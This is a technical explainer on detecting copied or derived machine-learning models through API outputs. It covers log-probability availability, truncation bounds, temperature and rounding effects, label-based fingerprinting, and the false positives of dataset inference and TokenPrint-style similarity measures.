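OpenAI offers token log probabilities for only some of its current models. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, so they don't return log probabilities. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-6 Sol do support it.

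When log probabilities are available, each output token comes with its own log probability and those of the top alternatives, in the format described in OpenAI's *Create a model response*. The maximum seems to be 20 tokens per position, because *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, specifies a value only for the 20 most likely tokens.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives the permitted number of alternatives as 1 to 20.

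| Service | Token probabilities | Number per position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| Google: Gemini on Vertex AI | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Fireworks, Together | Yes | Chosen by the caller |

Fireworks and Together host open-weight models for other companies. LangChain has a setting for how many top tokens Fireworks returns, and its reference for Together lists the same setting. No maximum is stated for either service.

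The documentation doesn't always match what users get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from 2026, one user received five alternatives from GPT-5.1 but got server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when asking for more than one. A later request for 20 worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who also asked for output in a fixed format got an empty list. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI masks the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. An examiner who mistook a masked value for a real one could see a large difference between two identical models.

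Google's users have had similar trouble. One found that Google's newer Interactions interface lacks the log-probability settings of the older one (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*), and another complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had been intermittent for almost a year. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three requests to an older Gemini 1.5 model. A test that needs thousands of scored prompts would be impossible under that limit.

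### Many confidence vectors fit one answer

Suppose a service returns the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities add up to 0.82. The other 0.18 could be concentrated on a hundred tokens or spread over 100,000. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the identified set as all the probability vectors consistent with such an output, and measures its size by the largest total variation distance between any two members.

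If the service returns true probabilities, the size of the set is normally the hidden tail mass, which is one minus the sum of the returned probabilities. Any two vectors in the set agree on every returned token. If the hidden mass is 0.18, they differ most when they put it on entirely different tokens. Their absolute differences then add up to 0.36, and half of that is 0.18.

This worst case requires enough hidden tokens, because none of them can be more likely than the least likely token returned. If that token has a probability of 0.002, spreading the hidden probability of 0.18 takes at least 90 tokens, and two vectors that spread it over entirely different tokens need at least 180. A language model's vocabulary is easily large enough, but a small classifier may have too few classes. For example, the leaf service's top two scores determine the third exactly.

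The uncertainty is much larger if the service returns raw logits. The examiner then knows how likely the returned tokens are relative to one another, but not how much probability they have in total. The size of the identified set becomes

U_K = (V − K) exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V − K) exp(τ)),

where

- V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K is the number returned
- A is the set of returned tokens
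- τ is the lowest returned logit
- Z_A is the sum of exp(z_v) over the tokens v in A, where z_v is the logit of token v.

No hidden token can have a logit above τ, so the hidden tokens contribute at most (V − K) exp(τ) to the softmax total. U_K is therefore the largest possible hidden tail mass. It is also the size of the set. If two vectors in the set have hidden masses s and t, the distance between them is at most ½(|s − t| + s + t), which equals the larger of s and t and so cannot exceed U_K. The distance reaches U_K when one vector has no hidden mass and the other has the maximum.

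For the leaf with logits of 2.0 for rust and 1.0 for blight, Z_A is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11 and exp(τ) is 2.72. With one hidden class, U_K is 2.72/(10.11 + 2.72), or 0.21, so the probability of "healthy" could be anything from 0 to 0.21.

With a large vocabulary, U_K is usually close to 1. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and returns the logits of 20. If those 20 tokens together are 10,000 times as likely as the least likely of them, U_K is still 0.91. For U_K to fall to 0.1, they would have to be about 900,000 times as likely.

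Nie and colleagues calculated U_K at 3,200 positions for a small Qwen3 model they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens.

| Logits returned | Average U_K |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.809 |

The true hidden tail mass was far smaller, averaging 0.176 with 20 tokens returned. The gap between 0.176 and 0.908 comes from not knowing the total. For a Llama model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, U_K averaged 0.942 with 20 tokens returned.

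Nie and colleagues studied extraction, in which someone tries to reconstruct a model from its answers, and did not compare models. Applying their results to comparison is an inference, but a fairly safe one. An examiner who can't tell which vector produced an answer also can't tell exactly how far that vector is from the reference's. By the triangle inequality, the possible distances span a range no wider than the identified set. For the Qwen3 model, that range would average at most 0.176 with true probabilities and at most 0.908 with raw logits. Total variation distance only runs from 0 to 1, so a range of 0.908 could rule out very little.

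More prompts would reduce sampling noise without narrowing this range, because each prompt has its own hidden tail. Choosing prompts on which the top 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability would narrow it, but competent models tend to agree on such prompts, so agreement there is poor evidence of copying. The bounds may also be too pessimistic, because Nie and colleagues treat every hidden tail as possible. A language model computes all its logits from a much shorter internal vector, so many tails could never occur. They note that methods using this structure might do better.

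They also tried narrowing the set by assuming that the hidden model was a fine-tuned version of a known one and that fine-tuning had raised each hidden logit by at most a fixed amount. With a limit of 1, the set's average size fell from 0.908 to 0.492. An examiner can't assume that the hidden model was derived from the known one, because the test is supposed to establish that. The method was also unreliable in their experiment, where even a limit of 5 failed at 21% of positions and reduced the average only to 0.752.

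Truncation probably hurts examiners more than copiers. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model solved 44.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 4.0% for the model it was made from. A student trained on the fine-tuned model's top scores for such problems solved 8.8%, one trained on its full logits solved 26.9%, and one trained on 2,000 of its written solutions solved 43.0%. A copier can therefore get almost all of this ability from text, but an examiner who gets only text cannot run any test that needs the suspect's scores.

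### Bounds on the distance between two models

The examiner can calculate the range of possible distances for each input. Suppose a service sorts photographs into ten classes, A to J, and returns only its three highest probabilities. The examiner runs the reference model and gets all ten.

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F to J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | hidden | hidden | hidden |
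| Reference | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

The suspect's hidden scores add up to 0.10. None of them can be above 0.05, or it would have made the top three.

Total variation distance equals one minus the probability that the two models share, which is the sum, over all classes, of the smaller of the two scores. For A, B and C, the shared probability is 0.65 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.83. The hidden classes add between 0 and 0.07:

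- **Smallest distance:** the suspect gives D the maximum of 0.05, gives E 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.03 over F to J. The models share 0.90, so the distance is 0.10.
- **Largest distance:** the suspect puts all of its hidden 0.10 on F to J, where the reference has nothing. The models share 0.83, so the distance is 0.17.

The true distance is therefore between 0.10 and 0.17. Without the limit of 0.05 per hidden class, the lower end would drop to 0.07.

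Ignoring the missing classes and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 can understate the distance between the two models' outputs. Here, rescaling gives 0.778, 0.167 and 0.056 for the suspect and 0.739, 0.227 and 0.034 for the reference. The distance between these vectors is about 0.06, which is less than the smallest possible true distance. This happens because rescaling leaves out D, to which the reference gives 0.10 and the suspect at most 0.05.

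Filling the suspect's missing entries with zeros gives a distance of 0.12, which happens to fall inside the range. The error from zero-filling is at most half the hidden mass, but it can make identical models look different. An exact copy of the reference would return A, B and D, with 0.05 of the mass hidden. Its zero-filled vector would be 0.025 away from the full reference vector, although the true distance is zero. The examiner can avoid this error by cutting the reference's vector to its own top three entries as well.

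A safer method is to combine all the hidden classes into one called "other". The suspect then has 0.10 in "other" and the reference 0.12, and the distance is 0.07. Combining classes can reduce the distance but never increase it, so the result is a lower bound on the distance between the full outputs.

The range depends heavily on what the service returns about A, B and C.

| What the service returns | Possible distance from the reference |
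|---|---|
| Probabilities for the top three | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Raw logits for the top three | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Only the labels A, B and C, in order | 0.04 to 0.73 |

From raw logits, the examiner learns only that the three scores are in the ratio 70:15:5, and U_K is 0.28. If the examiner sees only labels, the suspect could be almost identical to the reference or could give nearly equal scores to nine classes. A single ranked list is therefore very weak evidence, and a test based on labels has to combine many lists.

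A ranking against control models is still valid after truncation, although the test has less power. The rescaled value of 0.06 is wrong as a distance, but the examiner can still use it as a similarity score if the controls' outputs go through exactly the same steps. The p-value of (1 + b)/(m + 1) depends only on the suspect's rank among the controls, so truncation does not make an innocent suspect more likely to rank first.

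The loss of statistical power depends on the method. TokenPrint, a fingerprinting method for language models, had an AUC of 0.87 with five output tokens and 0.90 with its default of 20. The last-layer method that Yang, Liang and colleagues tested lost nearly all its power at 20 tokens.

If the service returns true probabilities, a KS test on top-class confidence gives the same statistic at k = 1 as with the full vector. The test uses only the highest score, which is always returned, and ignores the other scores even when they are available. In the ten-class example, it would use only 0.70 and 0.65.

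It also fails if the operator rescales the top scores to add up to 1 before returning them. At k = 2, the leaf service would return 0.731 for rust instead of 0.659, and every other leaf's top score would rise too. The reference's scores would not change, so even an exact copy would have a KS statistic above zero.

### Temperature

Operators often adjust a classifier's temperature after training so that, for example, about 70% of the predictions scored at 0.70 are correct. A temperature T changes each probability p_i to

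p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T).

Suppose the rival runs an exact copy of the firm's leaf classifier at temperature 2. The table uses the reference's top-class scores for the earlier ten leaves and assumes the remaining probability is split equally between the other two classes.

| Leaf | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
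| Exact copy at T = 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

At a score of 0.74, the copy's cumulative curve has reached 0.8 and the reference's only 0.3, so D = 0.5. The earlier suspect, whose weights might have been completely different, had D = 0.3. With ten leaves the test wouldn't reject in either case, but with 20 leaves the 5% threshold falls to 0.43. If the gap stayed at 0.5, the test would then classify an exact copy as different from the reference.

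Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes within an input, but it can change how inputs rank by top score. For example, an input with scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has a higher top score than one with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the first input's top score is 0.46 and the second's is 0.51, so their order reverses. A rank correlation between two models' top-class scores can therefore fall slightly when the models differ only in temperature.

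An examiner with at least two scores per input can correct for temperature by comparing logit gaps, because a temperature of T divides every gap by T. For the leaf with probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, the gaps between rust and the other two classes are 1.0 and 1.9. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.5 and 0.95. If dividing the original model's gaps by a single temperature gives the suspect's gaps on every input, the suspect's scores are what an exact copy would produce at that temperature.

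In the ten-class example, the reference's gaps are 1.18 between A and B and 1.90 between B and C, while the suspect's are 1.54 and 1.10. Matching the first gap would require a temperature of 0.77 and matching the second 1.73, so the suspect can't be the reference with a different temperature. It could still be a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning changes the gaps unevenly.

Gaps are also unaffected by hidden classes and by rescaling, since dividing two scores by the same total leaves their ratio unchanged. They work with raw logits too. The suspect service needs to return scores for only two classes or tokens, because the examiner can get the matching scores from the reference. When ranking the suspect among control models, the examiner should fit a separate temperature to each control as well as to the suspect. Adjusting only the suspect would make it look more similar to the reference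 than it should.

With language models, the examiner may not know whether the returned probabilities have already been adjusted for the sampling temperature. The examiner could check by sending the same prompt at two temperature settings, if the service allows it. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature and log probability settings from any request that uses reasoning.

### Rounding

Operators round scores to make responses shorter and easier to read. Suppose the rival's exact copy now runs at the original temperature but returns scores to one decimal place, with halves rounded up. Its ten scores become 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. At a score of 0.99, the reference's curve has reached 1, but the copy's is only at 0.8 because two of its scores are 1.0. The KS statistic is 0.2.

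The effect can be much larger for confident classifiers, even with finer rounding. Suppose half of the reference's top scores are between 0.995 and 1. A copy that rounds to two decimal places would return all of these as 1.00. Just below 1.00, the reference's curve would be close to 1 and the copy's would be about 0.5, so D would be about 0.5. This gap wouldn't shrink with more photographs, and a few dozen would be enough for the test to reject.

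The examiner can usually see how many decimal places the service returns and round the reference's scores the same way, which brings D back to zero for an exact copy. The KS test then tends to reject too rarely at its standard threshold, which is derived for continuous scores without ties. Swapping scores within each input, as described earlier, gives a valid p-value even with ties.

Rounding causes more trouble when combined with truncation. Each score rounded to two decimal places can be off by up to 0.005. If three rounded scores add up to 0.90, the hidden mass could be between 0.085 and 0.115. With 20 scores, the errors could in theory add up to 0.10 in either direction, more than half of the average hidden mass that Nie and colleagues measured. They list rounding and temperature among the changes that their formulas don't cover.

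Rounding also makes logit gaps unreliable when the scores are small. With rounding to two decimals, a returned score of 0.05 could originally have been anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055, so its original logarithm could be about 0.1 lower or higher. A returned score of 0.01 could have been anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so its original logarithm could be up to 0.7 lower or 0.4 higher. An examiner relying on gaps should probably use only the larger scores.

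### Identifying models from ordinary images and ranked labels

Changing the temperature does not change the order of the labels, and rounding can only affect it by creating ties. In *FBI* (2022), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer tested how well an examiner can recognize a derived model using only its output labels, with ordinary photographs as inputs instead of specially altered ones. They revised the method in *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (2023). The models are now so old that the exact detection rates are only of historical interest, but few experiments have compared top-1, top-3 and top-5 outputs so directly.

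Maho and colleagues started with 35 public ImageNet classifiers and made 1,046 variants, for a total of 1,081 models. Some variants had changed weights, through fine-tuning, pruning or lower numerical precision. Others had the original weights but changed each image first, for example by compressing it or by adding noise to several copies and taking a vote. They kept only variants that lost less than 15% of the original's accuracy. A family is one original model and all of its variants.

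#### When the examiner has every candidate

In the easier version of the problem, the examiner has a copy of every model that the service could be running. The examiner suspects one family and wants to rule out all the models outside it with as few queries as possible. Maho and colleagues use a greedy method, which means that it picks the best next photograph without planning further ahead:

1. Run every candidate model on a large collection of photographs and store the answers.
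2. For each photograph x, calculate the expected number of outside models that would remain after the query, s(x) = Σ N(y) × f(y). The sum is over the possible answers y. N(y) is the number of remaining outside models that answer y, and f(y) is the share of the remaining family members that do.
3. Send the service the photograph with the lowest s(x).
4. Remove every candidate whose answer differs from the service's.
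5. Repeat from step 2 until there are no outside models left, no family members left, or no photograph that would separate the rest.

Suppose 100 outside models remain. On one photograph, three-quarters of the family and 40 outside models output "tabby", while the rest of the family and ten outside models output "lynx". The expected number of outside models remaining after this photograph is 40 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.25 = 32.5. On another photograph, the whole family and five outside models output "lynx". The expected number is 5, so the examiner sends the second photograph.

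When this method reached a conclusion, it usually needed one query and never more than three. Occasionally it couldn't tell two variants of the same original apart, but it always found the right original. Only 0.28% of photographs could be used to determine a model's family in a single query with top-1 labels, though the share was higher with top-3 or top-5 labels.

Longer lists helped most when the examiner had to pick one of the 35 families without suspecting any in advance. One query identified 90% of families with top-5 labels but was rarely enough with top-1 labels. Maho and colleagues explain that training pushes every model towards the same correct first label, while the labels below it are almost specific to each model.

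These results depend on the examiner having a copy of every candidate model. If the rival had trained its own leaf classifier, the examiner wouldn't have a copy of it, and elimination could end with the wrong model because it was the last one left. The method is better suited to identifying which of several public models a service is running.

#### When the suspect may be an unknown variant

For models that the examiner doesn't have, Maho and colleagues compare the suspect with the reference statistically. They replace each list of labels with the position of the correct label, or with 0 if that label isn't on the list. A top-5 answer therefore has six possible values instead of trillions, which makes it feasible to estimate probabilities from a few hundred photographs.

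They then calculate the mutual information I between the reference's values and the suspect's. In the 2023 version, the distance is

D = 1 − I/H, with H = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x, y),

where p(x, y) has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for mutual information. H measures how varied these pairs of values are. The distance is 0 if each model's value determines the other's and 1 if the two are statistically independent. The examiner declares the suspect derived if D is below a threshold.

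With top-1 labels, each value is just right or wrong. The following invented example has 100 photographs, of which the reference gets 30 right.

| Suspect | Both right | Only reference right | Only suspect right | Both wrong | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 27 | 3 | 7 | 63 | 0.66 |
| Unrelated model | 24 | 6 | 40 | 30 | 0.98 |

The copy matches the reference's pattern of right and wrong on 90 photographs, yet its distance is well above zero, so the threshold has to come from experiments with real models. The method also discards useful evidence, because it doesn't record which wrong label each model gave. If two models both label a cat as a lynx, they count as no more similar than if one had labeled it a lynx and the other a sofa.

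Choosing harder photographs made the method much better at finding derived models. With 100 photographs, top-1 labels and a 5% false-positive rate, the 2022 version found 79.4% of them using random photographs. This rose to 91.1% when the reference misclassified 70% of the photographs, and to 95.2% when the examiner chose the photographs to which the known models gave the most varied labels. The 2024 test by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues uses only inputs that the reference misclassifies.

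Longer lists of labels, however, brought little or no benefit. The table shows the share of derived models found in the 2022 version when the reference misclassified 70% of the photographs.

| Photographs | Top-1 labels | Top-3 labels | Top-5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.0% | 47.9% | 39.3% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 91.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Maho and colleagues attribute this to the number of probabilities the examiner has to estimate, which is four with top-1 labels, 16 with top-3 labels and 36 with top-5 labels. With the same number of photographs, each estimate gets less accurate as the list of labels gets longer.

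The result also depends on how they scale the distance. In 2022 they divided the mutual information by the smaller of the two models' individual entropies, and they needed 160 photographs with top-1 labels, 200 with top-3 and 250 with top-5 to find 95% of derived models. In 2023 they divided it by H and needed 150, 110 and 140. Top-3 labels went from worse than top-1 to better, so an examiner shouldn't assume that either is better.

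Detection also depends on which version of the reference model the examiner has. In 2022, comparing suspects with the original model identified 91.1% of derived models, while comparing them with the most heavily modified member of the family identified only 28.4%. If the leaf firm has updated its classifier many times, it should compare the suspect with the version the rival could have obtained.

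#### Independence and error rates

The method's mathematics assumes that unrelated models give statistically independent answers, but competent models don't, as explained earlier. Maho and colleagues checked this on 583,740 pairs of models from their collection. On random photographs, the distance between unrelated models rarely reached 1. It came closer to 1 on the photographs the models disagreed on most, which is probably one reason these photographs worked best.

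The false assumption matters less because Maho and colleagues didn't use it to set the threshold. They compared each of the 1,081 models with the 34 originals it did not come from, which gave 36,754 unrelated pairs, and set the threshold so that 5% of these pairs fell below it. All 35 originals had learned the same ImageNet classes from the same data, so the threshold accounts for similarity due to shared training data. But the pairs come from only 35 original models, and a rival's classifier could resemble the reference more closely than any of these resembled one another.

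The method did better than IP-Guard, an older technique that uses altered images close to the decision boundary. In the 2022 version, it detected 97.4% of derived models with 200 photographs, compared with 72.7% for IP-Guard. Variants that added noise to the image and took a vote were the hardest to detect, but the detection rate was still at least 85% with 100 photographs. Later methods based on altered images, such as DeepCore, have reportedly achieved near-perfect detection with only ten queries, though on smaller images and far fewer models.

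Maho and colleagues excluded copies that perform a different task, and they assumed that the copier lacked the data or computing power to train a new model. Their results therefore don't cover distilled copies. They also warn that the method doesn't work on a classifier with almost perfect accuracy, because it relies on photographs that models misclassify. If the firm's leaf classifier were right 99% of the time, the examiner would need about 7,000 labelled photographs to find 70 that it misclassified.

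## How often independently trained models are mistaken for copies

Companies in the same business often train on similar data, which alone can make their models resemble each other. A test's apparent rate of false positives (independently trained models flagged as copies) depends heavily on which models its developers tried it on. Dataset inference, a well-known early method, produced no false positives in its first experiments but did produce them when other researchers chose harder cases.

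### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) is based on the idea that every stolen model contains some information from the owner's training data, however the model was stolen. The paper's detection rates are now of historical interest, but the dispute over its false positives is still relevant.

Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. A stolen model should therefore be harder to confuse on the owner's private training photographs than on new ones. The test checks this using only the suspect's labels:

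1. Take a photograph and choose a random pattern of noise.
2. Add more and more of that noise until the suspect's label changes, and record how far the photograph had to move.
3. Repeat with other patterns until there are 30 distances for the photograph.
4. Feed the distances to a small scoring network. The owner has already trained this network, using the reference model, to tell private training photographs from public ones.
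5. Use a t-test to compare the scores of private and public photographs. If the p-value is below the significance level, declare the suspect stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The test needs no control models because it compares one suspect model's behavior on two sets of photographs. With ten private photographs from CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy, 10⁻¹⁰ for a model trained from scratch on the stolen photographs, and 10⁻⁴ for a student model trained on the reference model's labels. Maini and colleagues concluded that ten examples were enough to claim theft with at least 95% confidence in most scenarios, and that 50 were enough for more than 99%. The exceptions included student models trained through queries on CIFAR-100, for which ten examples gave p-values of about 0.1.

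These p-values account only for the choice of photographs, not for differences between independently trained models. The researchers checked for false accusations using one independently trained model per dataset, and the test did not flag any of them as copies.

They also proved that the test works for a simple linear classifier. Each input has a part that determines its class and D further entries of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier partly memorises the noise in its training examples, so its average margin (its distance from the decision boundary) is higher on those examples than on new ones by Dσ². With a threshold halfway, the test gives the wrong answer with probability

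Φ(−√D / (2√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 900 noise entries, this is about 10⁻²⁶.

### An honest rival with similar photographs

In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues showed that this proof doesn't cover the way an owner would use the test. An owner wants to reveal only a few private examples. Suppose the owner trained on m examples and reveals k of them. For an innocent classifier, the average difference in margin between private and public examples is zero, but it varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of σ²√(2mD/k). The chance that it exceeds the threshold of Dσ²/2 is

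1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))).

With 50,000 training examples and ten noise entries, the formula gives these false-positive rates:

| Private examples revealed | Innocent classifiers accused |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 31% |
| All 50,000 | 13% |

With ten examples, the test is little better than chance. When k equals m, the formula matches the one in the original proof, so the original guarantee holds only for an owner who reveals everything.

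More noise entries would lower the error rate but also make the classifier worse. In the weak-signal case that Szyller and colleagues studied, accuracy could reach 99.9% with ten noise entries but at most 62% with 1,000.

They also proved that if two neural networks have the same structure and learn from separate samples of the same kind of data, their expected margins differ by at most some amount ε, with a probability of at least one half. They infer that the test will produce false accusations at least half the time, however many examples the owner reveals. This inference seems shaky, because ε grows with the size of the network's weights and could be so large that the bound is uninformative, so their experiments are better evidence.

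The independently trained CIFAR-10 model in the original experiments had an unusual advantage because it was trained on the same public photographs that the owner used as examples of public data when training the scoring network. To create a more realistic independent model, Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training photographs into two random halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and the independent model on the other, and used a third set as the public photographs. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives p-values from ten private photographs, averaged over five runs.

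| Model tested | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Honest rival trained on the other half | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| Honest model from the original design | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The rival model was trained on neither the owner's private photographs nor the public ones, so a sound test should have found no difference between the two sets. Revealing more private photographs made the false accusation stronger. The researchers did not solve the problem. They tried giving the scoring network more varied public data and then enlarging the network, but the rival's CIFAR-10 p-values were still around 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷.

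The test can also miss real theft. Szyller and colleagues simulated a thief who stole the whole dataset and trained on adversarial versions of the photographs, which makes a model less sensitive to added noise. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test didn't detect the theft. The stolen model's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Using more noise in the test didn't help detect the theft.

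More recently, *Holmes* reports three trials of dataset inference on two networks of different designs, VGG16 and ResNet18, both pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned separately. The test wrongly found theft in all three trials. *Holmes* proposes a competing method, but this result agrees with the earlier experiments.

Two companies can also end up with similar data by buying it from the same vendor, as Szyller and colleagues point out. An owner can keep its training data private, but it can't easily show that nobody else has similar data.

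### Language models trained on the same text

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how the similarity between language models depends on their relationship. They compared 32 open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 250 unfinished prompts. Some were easy ("The capital of France is"), while others required obscure facts, contained unfinished code or were in Chinese. They finalized the prompts before comparing any models.

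For each prompt, they list the 20 tokens that each model ranks highest and convert them to text, so that models with different vocabularies can be compared. The similarity of two lists A and B is their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of strings on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two lists of 20 have 13 strings in common, they contain 27 different strings between them, and the overlap is 13/27, or 0.48. The score for a pair of models is the average overlap over the 250 prompts.

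Some strings appear on many lists whatever the prompt, especially when two models share a tokenizer. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues compare one model's list for one prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, repeat this 200 times, and subtract the average overlap from the similarity score. The correction is about 0.03 for pairs of Llama models and 0.13 for pairs of Pythia or Qwen2.5 models, so without it the scores would be too high by different amounts for different families.

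| Relationship | Uncorrected | Corrected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Same family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The pairs in the top row are drawn from three Pythia models of different sizes. None of these models inherited weights from another, but on average they look more alike than the fine-tuned models and their bases do.

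The order of the top two rows is weak evidence, though, because each has only three pairs and the correction shrinks the gap from 0.09 to 0.02. The order also depends on which fine-tuned models the researchers counted. All three are R1 distillations, the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29 against their bases. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its base, but Wu and colleagues counted that pair in the "same family" row. Counting it as fine-tuned instead would raise the fine-tuned average from 0.39 to about 0.50, slightly above the Pythia models.

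Regardless of the average scores, a threshold low enough to catch the two distillations, which scored 0.31 and 0.29, would also falsely flag the typical Pythia pair. It would even flag GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, two older models from different developers that scored 0.40. Wu and colleagues attribute that score to related training data.

They also checked whether Pythia's shared recipe could explain the results. Pairs of different-sized models scored 0.46 whether or not they were trained on the data in the same order. They then compared the Pythia models with models that other projects had trained on the Pile. These scores come from the models' final outputs, while the main table uses a layer just before the end, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

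| Compared with Pythia | What differs | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Other Pythia models | Size only | 0.43 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project at the same organisation | 0.43 |
| RWKV-4-Pile | Recurrent design instead of a transformer | 0.43 |
| Cerebras-GPT | Organisation, tokenizer and training recipe | 0.35 |
| Models with no documented relationship | – | 0.15 |

Cerebras-GPT is close to the honest rival in the leaf dispute, because another company trained it from scratch in its own way on the same public data. It still scores more than twice as high as unrelated models. Two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7% of training, when the right answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so shared competence can't be the whole explanation for the similarity.

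Current commercial models probably don't share their training data as fully as these models do, but a smaller trial suggests that the problem isn't limited to the Pile. Wu and colleagues queried DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek developed R1 from, through its public service and compared its most common first tokens with those of 13 other models. Two R1 distillations agreed with it on 85% of prompts, but Qwen3-14B agreed on 86% and InternLM on 85%, and neither is an R1 distillation. These rates alone would give an examiner no reason to pick the distillations over the other two models. The comparison was more useful when the researchers could also test the model a distillation started from. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of prompts, and its R1-distilled version agreed on 79%.

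### Finding the right family but the wrong parent

Wu and colleagues also used their scores to search 33 candidates for the base model of each of five R1 distillations. The true base ranked first for one distillation and second for the other four. In two of those four cases, the chat version of the true base ranked first. In the other two, the top candidates were another R1 distillation and Qwen3-0.6B, a later model from the true base's developer.

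The one success was with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, whose true base is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. That version scored 0.31, and the next candidate scored 0.24. The result was useful because someone guessing from the tokenizer and the number of parameters would have chosen the general version.

A search like this always produces a best match, even when the true parent isn't among the candidates. When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases. When they also removed the other close relatives, the best match beat the second-best by less than 1% in four of the five cases. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the parent is missing, but five cases are too few to set a rule.

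An owner might expect full probabilities to work better than a list of tokens. Wu and colleagues tested this on the 26 models for which they had kept the full output, using the Bhattacharyya overlap:

Σ √(P_a(t) × P_b(t)),

where P_a(t) and P_b(t) are the two models' probabilities for token t. It is 1 for identical confidence vectors. The AUC was 0.765, compared with 0.942 for the overlap between the top 20 tokens. One likely reason is that the most probable tokens dominate the Bhattacharyya overlap, and good models tend to agree on those. The list gives equal weight to the 20th token, where they differ more.

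Both AUCs measure how well a score separates same-family pairs from different-family pairs. The Pythia models count as a correct match because they belong to one family. Neither AUC measures how well the method separates derived models from independent ones.

### Derived models that look less similar than independent ones

Zhu and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found the opposite error, in which derived models look independently trained. The tests they propose compare weights. As a baseline, they also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between models' next-token probabilities, the kind of measure an examiner who can only query the models would use. The table gives the logarithm of this divergence for eight models compared with Llama 2 7B. A lower number means more similar outputs.

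| Model | Relationship to Llama 2 | Log divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first generation) | Independent | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derived | −10.87 |
| Amber | Independent | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Derived | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Derived | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Derived | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | −8.38 |

Two of the four independent models, first-generation Llama and Amber, have outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama does, even though CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2. Three of the four are closer to Llama 2 than the derived models Orca 2 and Llemma are. When each derived model is paired with each independent one, the derived model is closer to Llama 2 in only seven of the 16 pairs. This gives an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, though the result is based on just eight models and one reference.

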